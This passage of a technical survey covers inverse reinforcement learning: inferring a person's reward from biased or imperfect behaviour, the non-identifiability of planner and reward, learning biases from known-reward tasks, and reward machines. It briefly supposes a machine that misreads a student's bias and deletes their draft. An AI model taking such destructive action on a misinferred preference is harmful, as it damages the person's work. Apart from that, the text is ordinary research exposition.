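| What the result covers | The worst bias for a given record | The average over records | The worst reward and bias |

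Skalse and Abate object to comparing rewards by their parameters, for the same reasons that led them to use STARC. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". Both criticisms are fair, but the STARC distance also has a drawback here. In the lever building, the demonstrator loses at most 0.001 by confusing 0.001 with −0.001. STARC counts this as a complete failure only because it compares the loss with the tiny amount at stake in that building.

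A demonstrator who is nearly indifferent between actions in one environment may have a lot at stake in another. Someone who loses 90 by pulling lever a and gains 10 for each step in room X is exactly indifferent between the levers. If a builder swaps the rooms, lever a becomes worth −90 to them and lever b becomes worth 90. The pessimistic theorem therefore overstates the harm when the reward is used in the environment where the observer learned it, but the optimistic bound provides little assurance when the reward is used elsewhere.

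### Tests with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues also tested whether ordinary biases cause large errors. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearby square worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The person either underestimated how often this happened or cared too little about the future. The observer assumed that the person had neither bias, and had to infer only the value of the distant goal.

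The error in the inferred value of the goal increased with the biases, but less than proportionally to the KL divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad and the simulated pilots either misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft or hadn't finished learning to fly.

The researchers then collected flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The pilots tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal model of the pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation program. As the mixture became more like the human pilots, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

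This is good evidence that some natural biases are nothing like the adversarial example. But in every experiment the observer had to infer only one number within a known range, which makes it unlikely that two very different rewards would explain the same behaviour. The test with human data also improved the model by mixing in the right answer. Someone trying to build a better model of people doesn't have that answer, and might correct one bias while making another worse.

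### When a bias reveals more

A bias that the observer understands can make inference easier. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of departure from optimal planning, most of which they produced by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, lowering the discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and raising the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic.

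One study first tested eight kinds of departure from optimal behaviour on 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who knew the demonstrator's exact bias watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each candidate. With enough data, every departure except a bias that distorts the perceived size of gains and losses could reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. Optimism revealed the most, followed by a mistaken belief about how much control one has over random events, and then Boltzmann noise.

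A demonstrator who departs from optimal behaviour can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one. For example, a small grid has two rewards, and the larger one is farther away. An optimal person always goes for the larger reward, so an observer can't tell whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted person takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0.

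Short-sightedness also helped in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others. The four candidate rewards differed in, for example, how much the driver cared about speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the average negative log of the probability the observer assigns to the true reward, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among four candidates gives the true reward a probability of 25 per cent. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way whatever their reward, so watching them was no better than guessing. Those who planned three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed.

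Chan and colleagues chose the most informative strength of each bias, so these results show how much a bias can reveal rather than how much it typically does. How much an observer can learn also depends on the short list of candidate rewards. If a demonstrator in the lever building ignores the future completely, an observer can easily distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2, because someone with Reward 2 sees only the charge of 8 and avoids lever a. But this demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about the rooms, so an observer who considered every possible reward could not tell someone who wanted room X from someone who just disliked the lever.

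The benefits disappear if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had some other bias, the loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases that the observer knew about. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial probabilities. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted person may go for the nearer reward because they don't look far enough ahead to take the other into account. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the other reward can't be much larger.

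Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limit on the number of steps planned ahead, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann noise. Discovering the kind of bias from behaviour is a separate problem.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes another case in which harder decisions reveal more, using one-off yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. If a doctor starts treatment whenever the chance of illness is above 20 per cent, the doctor must consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the doctor were always certain of the diagnosis, an observer could learn nothing about this trade-off from the decisions. With enough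 uncertainty, the observer can identify the trade-off exactly, even if the doctor doesn't decide optimally.

### Impatience that changes with time

Knowing a bias exactly doesn't guarantee that the observer can work out what would be best for the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show this for every form of discounting except the exponential one. They give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for 1, then exercise at a cost of 16 and enjoy a benefit of 30 one step later. This person discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

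−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

A second customer might simply like being a member. Buying the membership gives them a reward of 1, and exercising gives them −1 with no later benefit. If neither customer foresees a change of mind, both value buying at 1 and, after buying, both value exercising at −1. At temperature 1, each buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and then goes home 73 per cent of the time, so even an observer who knows exactly how they discount can't tell them apart.

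But from the starting point, the first customer's best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, while the second's is to buy it and go home. This couldn't happen with exponential discounting, because all the rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone may not be enough to describe the preferences of people who discount in other ways.

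A gym contract that fined members for staying away could distinguish the two customers. The first would have no reason to refuse it, because they expect to exercise, but the second would turn it down. The observer would still have to decide whether a customer's judgement when offered the contract or at the door of the gym counts, since at the door even the first customer would rather go home.

### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

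An observer can use a limit on how much reward a demonstrator's mistakes lose, without modelling the mistakes in detail. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, combine an optimal demonstrator with weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. The observer knows the maximum amount by which each weaker demonstrator can fall short of the optimal one.

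Suppose an expert always pulls lever a and a beginner always pulls lever b. The expert's behaviour shows which lever is better but not by how much. If the observer also knows that the beginner earns at most 2 less reward than the expert, the difference between the levers must lie between 0 and 2. The beginner's behaviour adds information only if it differs from the expert's and the limit on the beginner's loss is fairly tight.

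Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an expert. For each demonstrator, they find all the rewards under which that person's loss stays within a stated limit, then keep only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can lead to the right behaviour even if no demonstrator comes close to it, as long as the demonstrators' strengths together cover enough of the task and each stated limit is close to that demonstrator's actual loss.

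They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under that reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for a maximum entropy method. With 20 demonstrators, it was 0.043 and 0.550. The maximum entropy method barely improved because it treated the most common behaviour as the best, and at any one shortcut nearly all the demonstrators went the long way round.

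A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score on this test, because every behaviour is optimal under it. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues choose, from the rewards that pass, the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a much worse policy. This requires a policy known to be much worse.

They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

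Both approaches depend on someone knowing how much each demonstrator loses. A limit that is too low excludes the true reward, while one that is too high excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a high limit and lowering it while checking the results. This is possible in arithmetic, where anyone can recognise a correct answer. It is much harder with someone like Alice, because the observer can't tell how much she loses by eating the doughnut without already knowing what she wants.

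## Can the demonstrator's biases be learned together with the reward?

A machine that misunderstands why someone makes mistakes can also misjudge what that person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributes the behaviour to impatience may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

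A demonstrator's biases and reward cannot both be inferred from the same behaviour without some further assumption, even with unlimited data. Inferring the biases would be useful because nobody has a complete list of human biases.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner is a behavioural model that may contain any bias or error. The observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, and has to find a pair for which

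p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. A demonstrator who always pulls lever a may therefore want lever a, lever b or nothing at all. Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but here the rewards that fit the behaviour can produce every possible ranking.

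A machine that wants to help this person cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Its loss under a reward R is the difference between the highest value it could have achieved and the value it did achieve. Under −R, the best and worst policies change places, so

loss under R + loss under −R = best value under R − worst value under R

At least one of the two losses must be at least half of the right-hand side. Both rewards fit the person's behaviour, so the machine can't rule out losing half the maximum possible loss. If every reward in the lever building lies between −1 and 1, the levers can differ in value by up to 20. A machine that always pulls lever a could lose all 20, and one that chooses by tossing a coin could lose 10.

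Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine that receives its reward signal through a faulty channel, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought that extending the bound to preferences took little work and that the paper's real novelty was its result about simplicity.

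### Three absurd explanations

Scientists usually rule out explanations that seem contrived, such as a planner that ignores the reward, by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. By this measure, some of the simplest pairs are absurd. Their paper gives three examples, which are as follows for a demonstrator who always pulls lever a.

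| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: pulls lever a whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else | Pull lever a |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else | Pull lever b |

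The greedy pair gets the right lever in this building, but its reward only restates the policy, as log π does.

To see why these pairs are simple, suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour is a million bits long. One more instruction applies the planner to the reward to produce the policy. Another turns the policy into an indifferent planner and attaches a reward of zero. If these two instructions take 200 bits, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar additions produce the other two pairs. The true pair needs at least a million bits, so it can be at most 200 bits simpler than the indifferent pair.

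The true pair also has a mirror image. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the observed policy. For example, an optimal demonstrator with Reward 2 dislikes pulling lever a (−8) and likes room X (1 per step). Their mirror image likes pulling the lever (8), dislikes the room (−1 per step) and always picks the lever with the lower total value. For this person, lever a is worth 8 − 9 = −1 and lever b is worth 0, so they pull lever a too.

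Two minus signs turn one description into the other. Which of them is shorter may even depend on convention, because control engineers often write their problems as costs to minimise. A program that minimises a cost has exactly the form of the mirror image, and behaviour alone doesn't show whether to read its numbers as costs or rewards.

### What the proofs establish

The results about the three absurd pairs and the mirror image are theorems, but they assume a programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because one could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

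The length of the instructions also matters, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. An advantage of only 20 bits would make the true pair about a million times as probable as an absurd one. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the constant in an earlier draft might be large, and asked for an upper limit. The later version gives no number, only the condition that the constant feel "intuitively low enough".

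The theorems don't rule out that the true pair is itself the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is far from the simplest, but they call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. First, human biases are detailed. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of every such effect. Second, people disagree about what is rational. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes without finding one.

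These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but that isn't enough to establish the conjecture. A person's policy is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by calculating what the person wants and how they go about getting it. The absurd pairs, which have to include the policy, would then be slightly longer than the true one.

The best reply is that the true pair contains information the policy lacks. The pair implies that paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while paying more because the chocolate tastes better is not, but the policy contains only the payments. This reply would fail if a short program could work out from the payments which were mistakes, but nobody has found one. The conjecture is therefore plausible but far from proved.

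Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which is about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but an observer could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

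### Why more environments don't help

Swapping the rooms let the observer tell Reward 1 from Reward 2 only because the observer knew how the demonstrator planned. If the planner is unknown, the same experiment can't distinguish Reward 2 from its mirror image. After the swap, the optimal demonstrator with Reward 2 changes to lever b. For the mirror image, lever a is now worth 8 and lever b is worth −9, so a demonstrator who always picks the lower value also changes to lever b. The two demonstrators would behave the same way in every possible building.

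The indifferent planner can fit observations from more buildings by extending its list of what the demonstrator does in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing.

### Supplying the missing premise

Researchers who propose ways around the theorem all accept it and add a premise. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this need for a premise to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

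Some of these assumptions are very weak. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out both the anti-greedy planner and the mirror image. It doesn't rule out the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does, because by that standard nobody ever makes a mistake. To exclude that pair, the observer also has to assume something about mistakes.

People already make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. For example, most people who saw someone put salt in their tea would think that person had almost certainly mistaken it for sugar. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. A machine could learn what counts as a mistake from human judgements, but someone has to decide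 that those judgements are worth following. That is easier to justify when people agree, as with the salt, than when they disagree or when a person's answers change with the order of the questions.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because talking is behaviour too. Suppose Alice, who set off for the café and stopped for a doughnut, says that she regrets it. Whatever her reward, some planner would make her say those words. To learn what she wanted from what she says, the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say and know what they want. This is reasonable for many everyday questions, and it rules out a great many absurd pairs of planner and reward, but a record of her words and actions can't establish it.

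Looking at how a person reaches a decision, as well as the decision itself, could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has to match Bob's bet or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She would match the bet for the money if she thought she had the better hand, and to flatter Bob if she thought he had it, so the same action fits two exactly opposite rewards. Her reasoning would show which one she has, since in their example the player who wants money works out the odds from the cards, while the player who wants to flatter Bob goes by his confident manner.

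To use this evidence, the observer has to know which part of her brain, or of a program, represents the chance of winning. Sometimes even a complete description of the mechanism isn't enough. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one of two buttons, and to switch to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. One could say that it wants to press the first button and the outsider overrides it, or that it wants to do whatever the outsider signals.

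### Learning the biases from tasks with known rewards

If an observer knows that someone wants to win a game, the observer can recognise moves that lose the game as mistakes and learn from their pattern how the person plans. The observer can then look for the same pattern where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network's structure imitates the repeated Bellman updates a computer would use to plan.

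They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks, and compared two further premises. Under the first, the machine knew the rewards for 7,000 tasks and had to infer them for another 1,000. It trained the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies in the known tasks, then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards until the network reproduced the demonstrator's policies in the remaining tasks.

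In the second setting, none of the rewards were known, but the researchers assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One simulated demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. Of the biased ones, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, like Alice, and one sophisticated), one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

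| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal, no noise | Naive hyperbolic, noisy | Overconfident, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% | 7.0% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% | 79.2% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% | 86.3% |
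| The same without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of the improvement depended on starting from optimal planning. Without this start, the inferred reward was about as good as an arbitrary one. The version without it was still better at predicting behaviour. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from optimal planning. As the theorem allows, its planner and reward made good predictions together even though the reward was useless by itself.

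Assuming near-optimality also worsens results when the assumption is false. For the noisy naive discounter, learning from known rewards earned 98.5 per cent, while starting from optimal planning earned 75.8 per cent, slightly less than assuming Boltzmann noise.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network, and they recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about biases. Their results for demonstrators without noise support that conclusion, since an exact planner that ignored the biases did better than both learned planners with all six. But with noise, the exact planner earned less than half of the maximum with four of the six demonstrators, and its overall average was well below those of the learned planners. The paper reports no exact planner fitted to the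 noisy demonstrators, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the network and how much from ignoring the noise.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said that he could not formally define planning "in the same way", since a single planner could contain a separate rule for every grid. The code implemented the assumption that planning is the same across tasks by using one network for all of them, because networks tend to learn simple rules. Simplicity is therefore useful once another assumption has excluded the absurd pairs of planner and reward. Filan pointed out that the strength of the near-optimality assumption depended on incidental choices such as training time. He suggested penalising departures from the optimal planner instead, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

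Known rewards are less common outside games. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. A second ticket doubles the chance of winning the prize, so two tickets should be worth twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize. The observer then doesn't need to know how much people value each extra pound. But this assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the observer wants to measure.

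A planner learned in one kind of task may also be wrong for another. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of a shared planner very strong, because people probably have different biases in different areas. For example, someone who plans many moves ahead at chess may not plan ahead with money. The demonstrators in the experiment were all simulated, so it doesn't show how consistent real people's biases are.

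### Since 2019

Later researchers have mostly looked for assumptions that are easier to satisfy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) continues the approach with known rewards. Its main experiments with a simulated robot arm used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and a sample of the true rewards. In some demonstrations, the arm only gestured, reaching towards where an object should go without ever picking it up. Such behaviour can't be explained by assuming near-optimality, but a model trained on many gestures and the rewards behind them can learn what they mean. This training gives it no basis for interpreting a gesture whose meaning changes in a new task.

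Another approach is to fix the form of the bias and estimate its details. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses a model from cognitive science to infer what drivers pay attention to from how they drive. The paper applies the method to artificial drivers in situations taken from real traffic recordings. The method relies on the cognitive model's assumptions about which departures from good driving count as inattention.

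In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make a much weaker assumption, that the demonstrator learns well enough for the average loss per choice to shrink towards zero. This rules out the mirror image, a demonstrator who keeps choosing the worst action, because their average loss would not shrink. For choices without lasting consequences, an observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by treating the learner's previous action as the best one. If the learner loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 choices, and no single choice can lose more than 1, the observer loses at most 101.

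This is only enough for imitation, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the same premise isn't enough to infer the full reward, because for any method of inference there is a learner for whom the average error never shrinks towards zero. Once a learner settles on lever a, the observer knows that it is the better lever but, as with an optimal demonstrator, not by how much. Inferring the full reward again requires a more detailed description of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. The error does shrink if the observer also knows the sum of the rewards and knows that the learner's choices follow the softmax formula, with the right β and estimates that converge to the truth.

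A robot can also try to change the conditions under which people make mistakes. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot finds the features of a task that the first demonstrations left unclear and asks the person to demonstrate again with those features in mind. It then treats the new demonstrations as reliable about those features and unreliable about the others, and assumes that the person's reward has not changed. If someone carried a cup too close to a laptop the first time and keeps it well away after the robot mentions the laptop, the robot can attribute the first path to inattention. But the person may have taken the request as a hint about what the robot's designers wanted and moved the cup away out of politeness, in which case the first path accurately showed how little they cared about the laptop.

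## Must there be a reward that explains the behaviour?

An observer who tries to separate a demonstrator's biases from their reward assumes that the demonstrator has a reward. Whether this assumption can be wrong depends on which rewards the observer allows.

If the reward can be any function of the state and the action, the assumption that some reward explains the behaviour can't fail, because the reward log π fits any noisy policy π. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the demonstrator has a goal.

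If the observer restricts the form of the reward, there may be no permitted reward that explains the behaviour. With ten states and three actions, a reward that depends only on the state has 10 unknown numbers, while a noisy demonstrator's policy has 20 independent probabilities. Most policies fit no such reward, so a good fit would be informative. But a demonstrator who has a goal may also fail to fit, because the goal depends on more than the state.

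### Testing for consistent preferences

Economists test consumers in this way. Krishnamurthy sets out the classic result, which Afriat published in 1967. The observer records what a shopper buys at several sets of prices. The hypothesis is that one utility function scores every basket of goods, and the shopper always buys the highest-scoring basket they can afford. The utility must also rise with the amount of each good, because otherwise a constant utility would explain any purchases, just as the all-zero reward explains any behaviour.

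| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | £9 | £6 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | £9 | £6 |

On Monday, this shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining £3 on more apples, so they must prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday, they could have bought Monday's basket with £3 to spare, so they must prefer Tuesday's. No permitted utility function fits both choices.

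Afriat proved that the purchases fit some utility function if and only if there are numbers u_k and λ_k > 0 such that, for every pair of days j and k,

u_j ≤ u_k + λ_k × (cost of basket j − cost of basket k, both at day k's prices)

Here u_k is the utility of the basket bought on day k, and λ_k is the value of an extra pound on that day. In the example, Tuesday's utility must be at least 3λ_Monday below Monday's, and Monday's must be at least 3λ_Tuesday below Tuesday's, which is impossible. When the inequalities have a solution, the observer again gets a set of utility functions rather than one.

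Passing the test means little unless prices vary. If only the shopper's income changes, any purchases that use up the budget will pass. Failing doesn't necessarily mean that the shopper's preferences are inconsistent either, because the shopper may have been buying for a guest one day.

Another way to test a restricted reward is to use it to predict behaviour in a new environment. Suppose a demonstrator pulls lever a 73 per cent of the time. If only the rooms matter to them, they should pull it 27 per cent of the time after a builder swaps the rooms. If they still pull it 73 per cent of the time, either the restriction is false or another assumption is, such as the assumption that they know about the swap.

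### Comments on YouTube

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies a test like Afriat's to about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. It treats all the users who reacted to one category of video, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action is one of six reactions, each combining few or many comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes.

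Their model assumes rational inattention, which means that finding out the state has a cost, so the agent chooses how carefully to do it. The data must meet two conditions:

- Taking all the videos that got a particular reaction, no other reaction would have had a higher expected utility for them.
- If two categories exchanged their ways of gathering information, their total expected utility would not rise.

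When the researchers compared the categories in pairs, ten of the 18, containing 90 per cent of the videos, passed, and the other eight failed narrowly. When they dropped the second condition, all 18 passed, but the fitted utilities became less useful for prediction, with the model's mean squared error rising from 2.45 to 3.85.

Hoiles and colleagues report that these utilities predicted reactions to other videos with 83 per cent accuracy, but they numbered the six reactions from 1 to 6 and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps. On that scale, few comments with a positive balance is next to many comments with a negative balance. Only 5 of the 18 predictions were exactly right. Always predicting many comments and a neutral balance would have been exactly right 8 times and within two steps 17 times. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the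 utilities added little. The other videos came from the same categories, so the study didn't test whether the utilities would predict behaviour under new conditions.

### Goals that need memory

A demonstrator can have a clear goal that no reward for single steps can capture. For example, a patient takes one tablet every morning and then eats breakfast. Suppose the observer's state records only that the patient is in the kitchen, where they can take a tablet, eat breakfast or wait. A reward for taking a tablet would then apply to every tablet, so a machine that maximised it would keep giving the patient tablets.

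Over ten steps, the observer sees one tablet, one breakfast and eight waits. Under the Boltzmann-rational model at temperature 1, waiting must be worth log 8, or about 2.1, more than either of the other actions. The observer concludes that the patient wanted to wait and took the tablet by mistake. Including the patient's past actions in the state would solve the problem, because the reward could then be for the first tablet only.

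Some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step, even when they need no memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* treats a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures the task if all of these policies are optimal and no others are. For example, it may be acceptable to drive on the left in both of two streets or on the right in both. If both policies are optimal, then either side is optimal in each street, so the unacceptable policy of driving on the left in one and on the right in the other is optimal too. The paper gives the similar example of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

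The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. In tests on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting had some tasks that no reward could express, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, so someone who observed only one driver wouldn't notice the problem. A driver who always keeps to the left appears to prefer the left, and a machine given a reward for keeping left would do so even in France, where people drive on the right.

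Goals about what is possible cause a related difficulty. Suppose someone prefers room X to room Y because only X has an unlocked door, although they never use it. If a builder locks X's door and unlocks Y's, the person will prefer Y. One reward fits their behaviour before the change and another fits it after, but no fixed reward for being in X or Y fits both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that, apart from trivial cases, no fixed reward can capture a goal that depends on what the environment makes possible across all environments.

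### Reward machines

A reward machine lets the reward depend on a limited memory of past events. It has a finite set of nodes, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each event at each node. The patient's reward machine needs three nodes: nothing done yet, tablet taken, and breakfast eaten. Taking a tablet earns a reward only at the first node, and eating breakfast only at the second. If the state includes the current node, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

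Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour. At each step, the observer must record the state, the action and the events before the action. For any candidate machine, the observer can then work out the current node and how probable the recorded actions would be if the demonstrator were Boltzmann-rational. The algorithm starts with a random machine and repeatedly makes random changes to its rewards and transitions. It always keeps a change that makes the machine more probable, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The prior favours machines in which most events earn no reward and leave the node unchanged.

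Topper and colleagues tested the algorithm on three grid tasks. In one, the demonstrator fetches coffee and takes it to an office without touching the decorations. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 0.68 per run, compared with 0.55 for the demonstrator, who made random mistakes. When one coffee machine made stronger coffee worth twice as much, the agent earned 2.0 and the demonstrator 1.37. But they gave the algorithm the correct number of nodes and the possible reward values, and measured success only in the original grid, where different reward machines may lead to the same behaviour.

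Memory greatly increases the number of candidates. With three events and rewards of 0 or 1, there are only 8 possible reward functions without memory. A machine with three nodes has nine combinations of node and event, each with two possible rewards and three possible next nodes, which gives 6⁹ machines, or about 10 million.

More of these candidates may also fit the same behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) describes a robot that has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a third. The robot earns 1 per step for ever if it succeeds, but 0.2 once and then nothing if it makes the forbidden arrangement. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. When four nodes were allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit this behaviour, even before considering which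 rewards to attach to them. With a limit of three nodes, only one machine fit, apart from renaming the nodes, but it has one node for all random behaviour and so doesn't distinguish success from failure.

The results are better when every stage of a task affects behaviour. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order, Shehab and colleagues recovered the right machine, apart from the names of its nodes, using the robot's policy after every sequence of up to six events. But their general guarantee requires sequences as long as the number of states times the square of the largest possible number of nodes, which is 16 × 4² = 256 events here.

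That method requires the observer to know which events matter. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer those events too, using only the sequence of states and the policy. They still need a limit on the number of nodes, because a machine with a separate node for every history could explain any behaviour.

### Risk and several aims

Attitudes to risk can also require memory. Skalse and Abate consider a choice between a certain $900,000 and a 50 per cent chance of $2,000,000. The gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average, but most people would take the certain amount. Economists usually explain this by saying that the benefit of money grows more slowly than the amount. For example, if the benefit is the square root of total wealth, a person with nothing gets a benefit of 949 from the certain amount and an average of 707 from the gamble.

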